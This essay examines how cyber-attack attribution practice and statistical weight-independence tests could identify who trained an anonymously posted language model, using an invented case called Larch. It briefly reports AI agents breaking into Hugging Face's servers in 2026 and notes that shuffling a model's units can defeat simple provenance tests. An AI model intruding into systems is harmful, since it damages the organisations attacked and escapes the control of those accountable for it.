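# Cyber-attack attribution practice as a model for attributing AI models

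## What is being attributed: an attack, a model, a developer

Model attribution means naming the organisation that trained a given AI model. The task arises when a model appears without a named developer, or when there is reason to doubt the one named. Cyber security investigators have worked on a closely related problem since the late 1990s, trying to name the people and governments behind computer intrusions. They have developed methods of analysis, conventions for stating how sure they are, and procedures for accusing someone in public. How much of this applies to AI models is an open question that nobody seems to have worked through in print.

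### An anonymous file

In an invented case, a new account on a public site for sharing AI models posts Larch, a large language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text). The upload is 800 gigabytes and includes a page of instructions for running the model, but it doesn't name an author. Within a day, testers find that Larch performs about as well as the best commercial models, and no company has announced anything like it. A minister asks the national cyber security agency who trained it.

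Most of what the agency has is weights. A language model is a network of simple calculating units, and the weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the network's output. Larch has 400 billion weights, each stored in two bytes. Anyone who has the file of weights can run and alter the model, and once others have copied the file, nobody can take it back. Developers save the weights many times during training, and each saved set is called a checkpoint.

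The first and most expensive stage of training is pre-training, which uses an enormous body of text to produce a base model that developers use as a starting point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, with pre-training alone occupying tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Fine-tuning, which is further training of existing weights on new data, usually costs far less, and a different organisation may well do it.

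A developer can also use distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The developer needs only the teacher's answers, so the method works even when the teacher's weights are secret. Bengio and colleagues report cases in which researchers needed as few as 1,000 examples. A model's lineage is the chain of such steps that connects its weights to another model's. These costs leave the agency with few organisations that could have pre-trained a model like Larch, but a great many that could have fine-tuned one.

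The minister has several reasons to care. If Larch is a stolen copy of a company's unreleased model, that company has an intruder or a disloyal employee and may not know it. If somebody built Larch on licensed weights, the licence may forbid the use or require credit. If an organisation trained a model this strong without telling anyone, it may have evaded legal duties, such as those the EU's AI Act places on providers of general-purpose models, and it can presumably do so again. A more everyday reason is that a security team needs to know whether the model it runs has inherited a known weakness. The technology company Cisco gives this reason in presenting its *Model Provenance Constitution* (2026), a set of rules for deciding when one model derives from another.

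Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, counted 20 "stealth releases" from nine companies in 2025 and 2026, in which a developer offered a model to the public under a codename. One of them, Ox Alpha, appeared on the platform OpenRouter on 20 August 2026. Users tried about 300 times to trick it into identifying itself and got no credible answer. Six days after the launch, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI announced that Ox Alpha was its GLM-5.3-Flash. Asking the model would have been unreliable anyway, because copies of models from the same family, run on users' own machines, had identified themselves as Claude, another company's model.

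Until Zhipu released Ox Alpha's weights, outsiders could only send the model questions over the internet, whereas the agency already has Larch's weights. But Zhipu said Ox Alpha was its model, and whoever posted Larch probably will not come forward. Weights have surfaced without a named developer before, as with Miqu, a model from the French company Mistral AI that leaked in January 2024.

### Lin's three senses of attribution

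The question "Who did it?" is ambiguous even for an ordinary intrusion. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016), by Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford University, shows this with an invented case. Someone takes control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84 and knows nothing about it. George, who is in Greece, has hijacked her machine. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The head of the group, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior officer in Russia's security service, the FSB. Two weeks earlier, Ivan had grumbled to Sergey over dinner about some activity at a Defense Department site in San Francisco.

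Lin finds three things that an investigator could mean by attributing this attack. The investigator could be naming the machine or chain of machines that carried it out, the person at the keyboard (the perpetrator), or the party ultimately responsible (which Lin calls the adversary).

Attributing an attack in one sense does not attribute it in the next. Investigators can trace the attack from the San Francisco computer to Karen by taking an internet address from the logs and subpoenaing the internet provider to match it to a subscriber. Malware on Karen's computer may then point to an address in Greece. Even if somebody called George uses that address, somebody else may have stolen his login, just as the owner of a car that kills a pedestrian may not have been driving. To identify the person who used the machine, Lin's investigators need other kinds of clue, such as a question about the San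 Francisco site's security that George posted eight days before the attack in a private forum that US intelligence had infiltrated.

The step from George to an adversary differs in kind because it takes a political judgement as well as evidence. Lin compares this with a missile fired from a navy ship. By long convention, states answer for their armed forces, which is partly why warships carry national markings. The victim may therefore hold the state responsible unless the state can show that the captain acted without authorization. Lin sees no such settled convention for cyber-attacks. One could make a plausible case against Greece, where George sat; China, whose citizen he is; the crime group; or Russia.

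Investigators do not have to take these steps in order. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant published a report on an intruder group it called APT1. Mandiant had traced much of the group's traffic to blocks of internet addresses in Shanghai and had profiles of several members but, as Lin recounts, little certainty about their real names. It still said it had high confidence that the group belonged with Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, whose mission, resources and location matched. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a survey for the US Congress, lists 44 campaigns that the US government has attributed to states, with separate columns for the country and the perpetrating entity. For Salt Typhoon, a 2024 campaign against telecommunications companies, it lists the country as China and the entity as "N/A".

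According to Lin, which sense of attribution matters depends on what the person asking wants to do. A victim who wants to stop the damage needs to identify the machine the attack came from, a prosecutor the person who carried it out, and a foreign minister considering a protest the adversary ultimately responsible.

### Four questions about a model

Lin wrote about intrusions, so applying his distinctions to models is an inference. It is useful because "who trained Larch?" contains at least as many separate questions as "who attacked San Francisco?"

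Suppose the agency knew the model's full history. A company called Ostby pre-trained a base model and released the weights under a licence that requires credit. A smaller laboratory, Delmar, trained that base model for four more months. Pell, an investment fund, had ordered and paid for Delmar's work, owned the result and told Delmar to keep quiet. Then an engineer at the data centre that Delmar rented copied the final checkpoint and posted it as Larch.

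**Which weights does the model descend from?** Larch descends from Ostby's base model. Under Cisco's strict definition, two models share provenance only if a causal chain of weight derivation connects them. That chain can be any sequence of training from an existing checkpoint, distillation, exact copying, and mechanical changes such as compressing or merging weights. A shared design or shared training data does not count. The 7-billion and 13-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 2 therefore do not share provenance, although Meta made both, because neither started from the other's weights. Models from different developers can also share a lineage, so proving that Larch descends from Ostby's base model would not answer the minister's question.

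The definition is imprecise about distillation. Suppose Delmar had also trained Larch on answers it collected from a competitor's chatbot. People would ordinarily call that distillation. Cisco's rules count formal distillation as descent but currently do not count training on text that another model generated, and the two are hard to tell apart. Under the rules, reviewers who cannot tell which occurred must call the models independent, because a wrong finding of descent can lead directly to a licensing accusation.

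**Who did the last substantial training?** Delmar did, depending on what counts as "substantial". EU guidelines set one threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If Ostby spent 6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations on its base model, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. Delmar's 2.5 × 10²⁵ exceeds it, but 1 × 10²⁵ would not. The rule is meant to assign legal duties and may not suit other purposes. A round of fine-tuning that uses little computing can still change what a model will do, and a government worried about Larch's behaviour would want to know who did it.

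**Who published the file?** The engineer did, but trained nothing. People often treat the publisher's name as the whole answer, which can mislead them even when nobody is hiding anything. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) sorts 46 models that the American chip company NVIDIA published under its Nemotron name. The documentation traces 27 of them to weights from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, nine to Meta's Llama, and only 10 to NVIDIA's own base models. NVIDIA built AceReason-Nemotron-7B from a checkpoint that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had made by distilling its R1 model into Qwen weights, so Alibaba, DeepSeek and NVIDIA each have some claim to have trained it. NVIDIA disclosed all this, so no one had to investigate, but a buyer who saw only the label "American model" would learn little about where the weights came from.

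**Who is answerable?** A government might well hold Pell answerable, which commissioned the model and ordered the silence. That choice is partly a judgement about rules, as with Lin's adversary. The duties could fall on Delmar under the EU threshold. The engineer is the obvious defendant for the leak, and some people would blame Ostby for releasing powerful weights. Chang and colleagues treat operational control, meaning who hosts a system and who can update it, as separate from who released it or what it descends from. Control is a common reason for holding a company responsible for its product, but neither Delmar nor Pell controls what copies of Larch do once strangers are running them.

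Lin's three senses fit this case loosely. Ostby is in Karen's position, because investigators following the technical trail reach it early and it has done nothing wrong. Pell corresponds to the adversary. But George has no single counterpart, because Delmar made the model and the engineer released it months later. An agency that reports "we have found who did it" could mean either Delmar or the engineer.

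The information the minister needs depends on the purpose. To resolve a licence dispute, the minister needs to know the model's lineage. A theft inquiry has to establish whose checkpoint it was and who took it. For undeclared training, the relevant names are Delmar and Pell.

Attributing an attack carried out with an AI system is a different task from attributing the system itself. When AI agents broke into the servers of the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intrusion in detail, although the company did not know which model drove the agents. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported the answer within the week only because OpenAI volunteered it.

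### Three ways to answer the minister

There are three main views of how the agency should do its work. The first comes from intelligence practice and treats attribution as layered expert judgement, in which technical analysts, regional specialists and political advisers each answer the questions they are qualified to answer. Its best-known statement is Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan's Q Model. The second comes from machine learning and relies on statistical tests of whether two models' weights could have come from independent training runs. Supporters of independent attribution bodies hold the third view, and care more about who judges the evidence. They want an organisation outside any government or developer to do it, because an accusation from an interested party convinces few people who did not already believe it.

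On Larch, the three camps would disagree about what in the file counts as evidence and whether the clues that analysts find in malware have any counterpart in weights. They would also disagree about how to state certainty, with one camp inclined to use words such as "likely" and another to use probabilities from a test, and about when the government should publicly name Delmar.

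## The case for layered expert judgement

Supporters of expert judgement think the agency should investigate Larch the way a good intelligence service investigates an intrusion. They want its specialists to argue with one another, and someone senior to decide when the answer is good enough to act on. Rid and Buchanan, of the Department of War Studies at King's College London, argued for this approach in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2014). They drew on security companies' published reports, focus groups with analysts and interviews with former investigators.

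Rid and Buchanan argue that investigators reduce uncertainty by degrees, and that how far they get depends largely on the skill, time and money a government is willing to commit. They were arguing against three common assumptions: that the internet's design makes attribution a nearly insoluble technical problem, that attribution is all-or-nothing, so an investigator either reaches the culprit or gets stuck at a forged address, and that evidence is easy to interpret once found. Rid and Buchanan list briefings at the US Department of Defense and at a Chinese army workshop in Beijing, so their argument reached officials on both sides of the main rivalry in the field.

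### The Q Model

Rid and Buchanan's Q Model (the Q stands mainly for "questions") divides attribution into three layers. At the tactical layer, technical analysts ask how the intruders got in, what code they ran and which servers they used. At the operational layer, analysts ask what kind of operation it was and what sort of group could have run it. They combine the technical findings with other intelligence and regional knowledge, and set out competing hypotheses. At the strategic layer, senior analysts and political leaders ask who is responsible and why, and what response would fit.

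Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, shows the difference between a tactical question and an operational one. Technical analysts found that it exploited four or five previously unknown software flaws and took over industrial controllers. An operational analyst asks what the attackers needed to build it. They had to know which devices set the speed of the centrifuges and at what frequency the centrifuges would start to shake. They also had to get the same model of centrifuge so they could test the malware in advance. Rid and Buchanan conclude that probably no private group, and few governments, could even have tested Stuxnet, a conclusion an analyst can reach without reading any more of the code.

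Operational analysts also have to decide where an attack begins and ends. In 2011 intruders broke into the security firm RSA and compromised SecurID, a login system that many governments and businesses relied on. Intruders reportedly then used what they had learned to get into Lockheed Martin, so RSA may only have been a way into a defence contractor. A team that investigated only the RSA breach could have got every technical fact right and still misunderstood the attack.

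At the strategic layer, the same facts can support very different explanations. Rid and Buchanan suggest that an intrusion that causes a brief power cut could be a warning shot, a failed attempt at something much larger, or an accident by spies who did not understand the network. The traces on the utility's computers might be identical in all three cases, so to choose among them, analysts need to know what the suspected state wants and how it usually behaves.

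For this reason, uncertainty tends to grow at the higher layers. Analysts can often work out how intruders got in from what they left on the victim's machines, but they have to hypothesise a motive and then test it. More technical detail about the malware may not make the motive any clearer. Rid and Buchanan make an exception, however, for some crimes where the motive is plainly money. The APT1 case also fits the pattern badly, because Mandiant was more certain of the army unit than of its members' real names.

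Most investigations start at the bottom, when an automatic scan turns up a known malicious file or address. Some start higher, when an intelligence service learns of an operation from an intercepted conversation before any computer raises an alarm, or even before the operation begins. The service can then tell the technical analysts where to look. Findings then move in both directions, as analysts may rule out a hypothesis because of a new detail or return to the logs to test a new hypothesis.

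Checklists suit attribution badly, and the analysts in Rid and Buchanan's focus groups unanimously distrusted them. One reason is that every case runs in a different order. A better reason, implied by their examples, is that a clue's value depends on its context. Shared code is poor evidence when any criminal can obtain it. Yet researchers were reasonably certain that Stuxnet's developers also wrote Duqu, a later spying tool, because the two shared key modules that few people could have had. Only someone who knows the field can tell which situation applies. A fixed list might also help attackers, since an adversary who knows which clues count can presumably plant them. In a later talk, which The CyberWire's *Attribution* reported, Rid stressed that investigators face a human adversary who adapts.

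Rid and Buchanan are harsher about formal calculation. They hold that no technical routine can calculate or fully automate attribution, and they warn that abstraction can hide a lack of insight. Their example of false precision is a 2014 paper by Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev that modelled the timing of cyber conflict. This objection to calculation is the weakest part of their case, because they assert it more than they argue for it. An analyst could agree that no formula can identify the culprit and still want to estimate part of the problem, such as how often two unrelated programs happen to share a particular module. Rid and Buchanan say little about that position.

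### Aperture

Even skilled analysts can do little without evidence. Intelligence officers use the term "aperture" for the range of sources available to an investigation. Rid and Buchanan argue that a wide aperture matters most at the upper layers. Attack code rarely reveals a motive, but a phone call between the people who ordered the attack might.

Rid and Buchanan's main example is Moonlight Maze, which they call the first large state-on-state computer intrusion campaign. It came to light in 1998, and its targets included the US Defense and Energy Departments, NASA, defence contractors and universities. The intruders took material ranging from helmet designs to atmospheric data. The scale of the campaign at first overwhelmed the FBI's investigators. In early 1999 the Defense Department joined in, and the intelligence staff of its new cyber task force started from the forensic data the FBI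 had collected. They added signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and human intelligence (reports from people). They also checked old aerial and satellite images of suspected buildings for recently installed communications equipment. With these sources, the investigators attributed the campaign to the Russian government with what Rid and Buchanan call a reasonable level of certainty.

The case supports the claim that forensics alone would have fallen short, but readers have to take this on trust. Rid and Buchanan rely on their own interviews with former members of the investigation and do not say which intercept or informant settled the matter. Attribution with a wide aperture often has this limitation, because an agency's best evidence may be the evidence it least wants to publish.

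Rid and Buchanan conclude from cases like this that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. Private teams see only what appears on their customers' networks. *Draw me like one of your French APTs* (2019), a paper from inside the industry, accepts much of this and describes how private teams' descriptions of attackers vary with what each team can see, its position and its incentives. Still, nearly all the published evidence that Rid and Buchanan use comes from companies, and one company's report shows how far a private team can get.

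### From a nickname to an army unit

The American security company CrowdStrike had been tracking a group it named Putter Panda, which spied on satellite and aerospace companies. CrowdStrike's *Putter Panda* (2014) connects the group to a unit of the Chinese army through one man's online activity.

The group's malware received commands through a set of internet domains. Someone had registered several of them with email addresses containing the nickname "cpyy". Another domain, cpyy.net, listed its owner as Chen Ping. Blogs under the nickname belonged to a man in Shanghai who gave his occupation as "military/police". He had also posted photographs in albums titled "dormitory" and "office". One showed two hats that looked like those of Chinese army officers, and others showed a building with large satellite dishes outside.

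A second trail started from a domain the malware had used in 2008. In 2009 the domain's registration details changed to include a street address in Shanghai. CrowdStrike looked up the address on satellite images and found what appeared to be the building in the photographs, with the same dishes. A Chinese government web page about theatrical performances listed the same address for Unit 61486 of the army. According to a public report on the Chinese military, that unit worked on satellites, which matched the choice of victims.

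CrowdStrike attributed Putter Panda to Unit 61486 with high confidence. Its strongest evidence was that two separate slips, in the photographs and in the domain registration, led to the same building. The argument is weakest on Chen Ping's own role, because registering a domain is different from breaking into a company, and nobody had seen him do that. CrowdStrike's *Hat-tribution to PLA Unit 61486* (2014) concedes that the company's unclassified material contained no "smoking keyboards" and that the company went by the balance of evidence. CrowdStrike had also checked what times of day the attackers built their tools, but called the result inconclusive.

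Rid and Buchanan found the case convincing, and it explains why they care about individuals. Soldiers wear uniforms and aircraft carry markings, so a victim can usually identify an air force without knowing the pilot's name. Hackers carry no markings, so an investigator may have to identify one person first and then trace that person to an organisation. Rid and Buchanan report that two other leading firms, FireEye and Kaspersky, were more sceptical of research into online personas.

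Supporters of expert judgement stress that nobody could have written the procedure in advance. A sensible checklist would not include theatre listings or hats in the background of a dormitory photograph, so an analyst had to notice them and see that they mattered.

### Adding structure

Many practitioners nevertheless wanted something firmer than a trained eye, and some had begun before the Q Model appeared. Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz (2013), in *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis*, a US Defense Department report, set out to make the work measurable, testable and repeatable. Their basic unit is the event, a single step in an attack. Every event has an adversary, a capability (the tool or technique), some infrastructure (such as a server or domain) and a victim. The name comes from drawing these four as the corners of a diamond. Analysts attach a separate confidence value, *c*,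 to each:

E = ⟨ ⟨adversary, c₁⟩, ⟨capability, c₂⟩, ⟨infrastructure, c₃⟩, ⟨victim, c₄⟩, … ⟩

The dots stand for further entries such as the time, the phase of the attack and its result. For one step in the Putter Panda campaign, an analyst might enter the group's remote-control program as the capability, the 2008 domain as the infrastructure and a satellite company as the victim. The adversary entry would be blank. Caltagirone and colleagues expect blanks and treat each one as a gap in knowledge to fill. The usual way is to "pivot" from one corner to another, for example from the program to the domain, from the domain to its owner, and from the owner to other domains and victims. CrowdStrike worked in much this way. The model also separates the operator who carries out an intrusion from the customer who benefits, which is close to Lin's distinction between perpetrator and adversary.

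Rid and Buchanan complain in a footnote that the Diamond Model's mathematical notation may suggest more precision than the model has. The complaint has some merit, but the model leaves the confidence values undefined, so each organisation decides what they mean, and the notation doesn't calculate who was responsible. In practice the model is a disciplined way of keeping notes, and analysts could use it while asking Rid and Buchanan's questions. The main disagreement is about automation, since Caltagirone and colleagues hope that software will eventually sort events into campaigns.

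Later schemes borrow from one model or the other. Zeltser, in *Six Signals for Threat Attribution*, keeps the three layers and has analysts weigh six kinds of signal across them: the victim, the intent behind the targeting, tradecraft, tools, traces of identity, and infrastructure. The *Threat Attribution Framework* from the security company TrendAI builds on the diamond. Its analysts group related activity into clusters early and give a cluster a final name only when the data support one. DomainTools' *Conceptualizing a Continuum of Cyber Threat Attribution* likewise treats attribution as a range of possible answers instead of a yes or a no. A company that works this way can warn customers that one group carried out five intrusions without guessing which government the group serves. An agency could similarly report that two anonymously uploaded AI models came from the same source before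 it knew who the source was.

The US government set out its own practice in 2018 in *A Guide to Cyber Attribution*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates American intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Cyber Threat Framework*, the web page that presented the guide, describes it as a set of best practices with a simple rubric for describing an attribution when information is incomplete or contradictory. The rubric therefore standardises how analysts report a judgement but leaves the judgement to them. According to the Congressional Research Service, government investigators usually look first at the attack itself, including the attackers' techniques and malware, and then at the infrastructure behind it. They combine this with analysis of what the attacker wanted, and they check the victim's account against other sources.

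There is still no common standard for attributing cyber-attacks. OODA Loop's *It's 2024 Time to Have Attribution Standards in Cyberspace* (2024) argues that governments can use classification to avoid scrutiny and that companies aren't held accountable when they are wrong.

### Larch in three layers

Nobody appears to have applied the Q Model to an AI model, so what follows is an inference from how it works on intrusions. The agency does not yet know about Delmar, Pell or the engineer. It has the file and the account that posted it, and a minister wants a name.

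At the tactical level, engineers who have trained large models would study the file, and ordinary cyber investigators would study the upload. The engineers would try to work out how someone made the weights. They might conclude with near certainty that Larch descends from Ostby's published base model, and give a rough estimate of how much further training it had. The investigators might trace the upload to a rented server and stop there. Staffing is already a problem at this level. Few governments employ many people who have trained a model of this size, and the people who know Ostby's weights best work for Ostby, which has its own interest in the answer.

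Operational analysts would then ask what it took to produce Larch, as they did with Stuxnet. Suppose the engineers put the extra training at between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second completes about 10²¹ in a month. The job therefore needed between 10,000 and 50,000 chip-months, or somewhere between 2,500 and 12,500 chips running for four months. Whoever trained Larch owned or rented that many chips, and somebody supplied the electricity. The agency now needs people who know the data-centre market and people who can follow money. It also needs hypotheses that predict different things:

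| Hypothesis | What the agency should find if it is true |
|---|---|
| Ostby trained Larch as its next product and lost control of it | Ostby holds the same checkpoint, or earlier ones from the same training run |
| Another laboratory built on Ostby's weights and an insider leaked the result | A large chip rental with no product to show for it, and no sign of a break-in |
| Intruders stole the model from such a laboratory | Traces of a break-in, and perhaps an attempt to sell the model or demand a ransom |
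| A government had Larch trained and released it to undercut foreign companies | State money behind the computing, and a planned release |

Suppose a data centre's billing records show Delmar renting 6,000 chips for four months. An investigator also finds that the account that posted Larch shares a username with a member of a forum for data-centre technicians, who works in the same building. Following this lead would repeat the Putter Panda method of tracing a nickname to a person and then to an organisation. It carries a risk that CrowdStrike did not face in the same form, because the person identified published the model but had no part in training it. An analyst who forgot this difference would accuse that person's employer of training the model. By also using the rental records, the operational team could reasonably conclude that Delmar did the last substantial training and that an insider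 leaked the result.

Senior officials take on the strategic questions of who is answerable and why they kept quiet, with help from lawyers and people who understand technology investment. Bank records might show that Pell paid Delmar, but funds routinely pay laboratories. The officials would need a contract, an email or a witness to conclude that Pell ordered both the work and the silence. They might never learn the motive. Pell could have wanted to avoid regulation, surprise competitors or serve a client it would rather not name, and further study of the weights would not show which. A careful team might report that Pell paid for Larch and that its reasons are unknown.

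The agency could also start its inquiry with Pell if the financial regulator had been wondering for months why an investment fund was paying for so many chips. The engineers would then only have to check whether Larch fits.

The agency may have one advantage over the Moonlight Maze investigators. A laboratory leaves invoices, leases, employment contracts and electricity bills, and the agency can obtain them by court order if the laboratory operates under its own country's laws. For a laboratory abroad, the agency would have to rely on intercepts and informants, and its intelligence services may have spent much less time watching AI laboratories than foreign armies. How much effort the agency makes, if any, depends on the stakes. Rid and Buchanan observe that governments put more into attribution when the damage is greater. A model as strong as Larch would justify a large team, while a mediocre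 one would probably get little effort.

### Whether anyone could repeat the judgement

If attribution depends on expert judgement, two experts may disagree, and nobody can rerun their judgements to find out who is right. Rid and Buchanan themselves provide some evidence for this objection. Companies and agencies use different methods to group intrusions into campaigns, so one team may report a large campaign where another reports a small one. Prejudice can also distort an expert's judgement. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators discovering that a few local Shia activists carried out the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. The investigators might assume that Iran had directed the activists, even without good evidence of a link. Managers who pass such a report upwards can make the bias worse.

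Supporters answer that a well-run process keeps its experts' judgement in check. Analysts have to set out rival hypotheses and test them. Leaders who did not do the analysis look for weak assumptions and ask for alternatives. If enough is at stake, a red team, a separate group whose job is to find fault, repeats the entire process. In the Saudi example, somebody would have to argue that the activists acted alone, and the first team would have to produce evidence that they did not. Publication also lets outsiders check the work. Once Stuxnet was public, several companies and research institutes took its code apart and published detailed reports on different aspects of it. CrowdStrike's report gives Chen Ping's birthday as 25 May 1979 in one place and 29 May in another. The error hardly affects the conclusion, but outsiders can see it only because the company published its evidence.

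This is a reasonable answer, and structured records make it stronger because two teams that fill in the same diamond can at least find the link on which they disagree. A red team adds more when it is independent of the first team. If it knows the first team's conclusion, uses the same intercepts and reports to the same minister, it will probably miss the same things. On Larch, both teams might depend on Ostby's engineers, and both would go wrong if Ostby misled them. Rid and Buchanan compare attribution to a criminal investigation that ends in front of a jury, but Delmar, unlike a criminal defendant, would have nobody to argue its side.

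The agency also cannot learn from a second opinion how often its experts are wrong. Rid and Buchanan argue that investigators have long attributed attacks successfully, but they do not count right and wrong answers. They probably could not have done so, because accused states seldom confess. The known successes may also make the method look more reliable than it is. Rid and Buchanan write that the most convincing published evidence came from attackers' mistakes, and that the quality of attribution falls when the adversary is careful, skilled people are scarce or the decision cannot wait.

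An agency can measure its experts' error rate on AI models in a way that is mostly impossible in espionage, because developers sometimes confirm that a model is theirs, as Zhipu did with Ox Alpha. The agency could ask its experts to name the developer of each new codenamed release before the announcement, write down their reasons and record how often they are right. The 20 releases that Xi counted are a small sample, and companies that plan to reveal themselves may hide less carefully than Delmar did. But the agency would have some idea of how often its experts are wrong before the minister acted on their judgement.

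## The case for statistical tests on the weights

Nobody knows how often expert investigators name the wrong attacker. Supporters of statistical testing think the agency can do better with Larch, at least in identifying which weights it descends from. The agency has the entire model, whereas investigators of an intrusion have only the traces the attacker failed to delete. It can also give exact copies to other laboratories so they can repeat the whole analysis.

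The main advantage of statistical tests on the weights is a known error rate. Analysts who found that Stuxnet and Duqu shared key modules could argue that few people had access to those modules. They could not calculate how often two unrelated teams would produce the same overlap, because nobody can rerun the writing of Stuxnet to see how else it might have turned out. A statistician can do something close to that for a language model, with little computation.

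### Shuffling the units

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, explain how. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that it tries to reject. Here the null hypothesis is that the weights of two models, θ₁ and θ₂, are independent:

H₀: θ₁ ⊥ θ₂

Before training, a developer sets a network's weights to random numbers. Zhu and colleagues call two models independent if their starting weights were drawn separately. Independent models can still share training data, and one can even be distilled from the other.

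The test relies on the order of the units. Each layer of a network contains thousands of hidden units, and the weights file has to list them in some order. That order doesn't affect what the model does. If somebody swaps units 1 and 2, along with all the weights into and out of each, the model gives the same answers as before.

The order is also an accident. The starting numbers are random, so every order was equally likely, and the usual training methods treat a unit in the same way wherever it sits. Write θ⁰ for the starting numbers, A for the whole of training and π for a reordering. Then:

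π(A(θ⁰)) = A(π(θ⁰))

Reordering a trained model's weights gives the same result as reordering its starting weights and then training. The developer could therefore just as easily have ended up with a reordered copy. Statisticians call such copies exchangeable, and making one requires no training.

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights but keeps the units in the same order, so unit 1 of a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 1 of its parent. Two independently trained models may learn similar units, especially from similar data, but nothing would put those units in the same order. Similar units are therefore unsurprising, but a matching order needs an explanation, as it would in two shuffled packs of cards.

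To run the test, the agency picks a score that measures how similar two models are, position by position. It scores the original pair, then makes T randomly reordered copies of one model and scores each copy against the other model. The p-value is:

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the original) / (T + 1)

Suppose the agency makes 99 reordered copies of Ostby's base model and compares each with Larch. If no copy scores as high as the original, p = (1 + 0)/100 = 0.01. If the two models were independent, the original would be one of 100 equally likely orders, with a one in 100 chance of scoring highest. If 61 copies scored at least as high as the original, p would be 0.62 and the agency would have no evidence of a link.

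An agency that declares a match only when p is 0.01 or less will therefore wrongly link one independent pair in 100, whichever score it picks and whatever data the developers used. This guarantee requires assumptions about how only one of the two models was trained. Ostby can vouch for its own training, so the agency doesn't have to trust whoever made Larch. Some unusual training methods break the assumptions, such as setting each unit's learning rate according to its position. The p-value is not the probability that the models are independent, and converting it into that probability takes further assumptions.

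An error rate of one in 100 is too high for a wide search. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) puts the number of model repositories on Hugging Face at 2.9 million. If the agency could compare Larch with all of them, it would get about 29,000 matches by chance. It could lower the error rate by making more copies, but it would need about a billion copies to reach a p-value of one in a billion.

Zhu and colleagues avoid this with a different score. They pair each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then check whether the partners sit in the same positions. If a layer had five units, two independent models would have a 1 in 120 chance of lining up perfectly (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders). A layer of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 units, so a perfect match by chance is far less likely. A standard formula for rank correlation converts the degree of alignment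 into a p-value without any copies. Since the order in one layer is independent of the order in the next, they can also combine the p-values from all the layers into one much smaller p-value.

### Twenty-one models with known parents

Zhu and colleagues checked the tests on 21 public models with the same design as the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. Developers had trained six from scratch and made the other 15 by fine-tuning, and public documentation shows which models came from which. The 21 models form 210 pairs, of which 69 are dependent and 141 independent.

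The tests identified all 69 dependent pairs. The table gives some results for Llama 2 itself. The distance test adds up the differences between weights and uses 99 reordered copies, so its p-value cannot fall below 0.01. The matching test pairs units.

| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Descends from Llama 2? | p, distance test | p, matching test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaMA 7B | No | 0.98 | 0.60 |
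| Amber | No | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | 0.01 | about 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less |
| Code Llama | Yes | 0.01 | about 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less |
| Llemma | Yes | 0.01 | about 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less |

The limit is 10⁻³⁰⁸ because computers cannot store much smaller numbers in their standard format. With p-values this small, the agency could search millions of models without worrying about chance matches.

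Llemma is the most relevant case for Larch. Its developers trained it on 750 billion more tokens (pieces of words) than Llama 2, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training. In the invented case, Delmar used about 42% as much computing as Ostby had. That is slightly more, but the p-value for Llemma is so small that the test would very probably still work.

Meta trained both the original LLaMA and Llama 2, yet the tests rightly treat them as unrelated, because neither started from the other's weights.

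Zhu and colleagues also looked for false matches where they seemed most likely. They trained two models with the same design on the same data, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. Four tests at four stages of training gave 16 p-values. The lowest was 0.027, which is unremarkable among 16. Comparing models' predictions worked much worse than comparing their weights. Code Llama's predictions differed more from Llama 2's than the original LLaMA's did, even though only Code Llama descends from Llama 2.

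The matching test also confirmed that Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, shares weights with the 70-billion-weight Llama 2.

### When someone has disguised the weights

None of the 21 developers was trying to hide anything. The engineer who posted Larch could have shuffled its units first without making it work any worse, and its p-value against Ostby's base model would then have looked like that of an unrelated model. A high p-value is therefore only weak evidence of independence, though a low one is still strong evidence of a link. The tests also fail if the two models have different designs, because the units then have no common positions to compare.

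Zhu and colleagues designed another test for these cases, which makes no assumptions about design or training. It uses a type of layer found in most current language models:

f(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux))

Here x is the input to the layer; G, U and D are tables of weights; σ is a simple function; and ⊙ means multiplying two lists item by item. Each hidden unit has one row in G and one in U, and the layer multiplies their results. Anyone who shuffles the rows of G must shuffle the rows of U in the same way, or the model will stop working properly. The test pairs the units of two models once by their responses through G and again by their responses through U. If one model descends from the other, the two pairings agree, whatever order the units are in.

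With this test, the p-value is no longer exact. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that nobody can shuffle G without also shuffling U, but they have not proved it, and nobody can list every way of altering weights that leaves a model's answers unchanged, so they rely on experiment. Across the 141 independent pairs, the test's results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. For every dependent pair, the result was practically zero.

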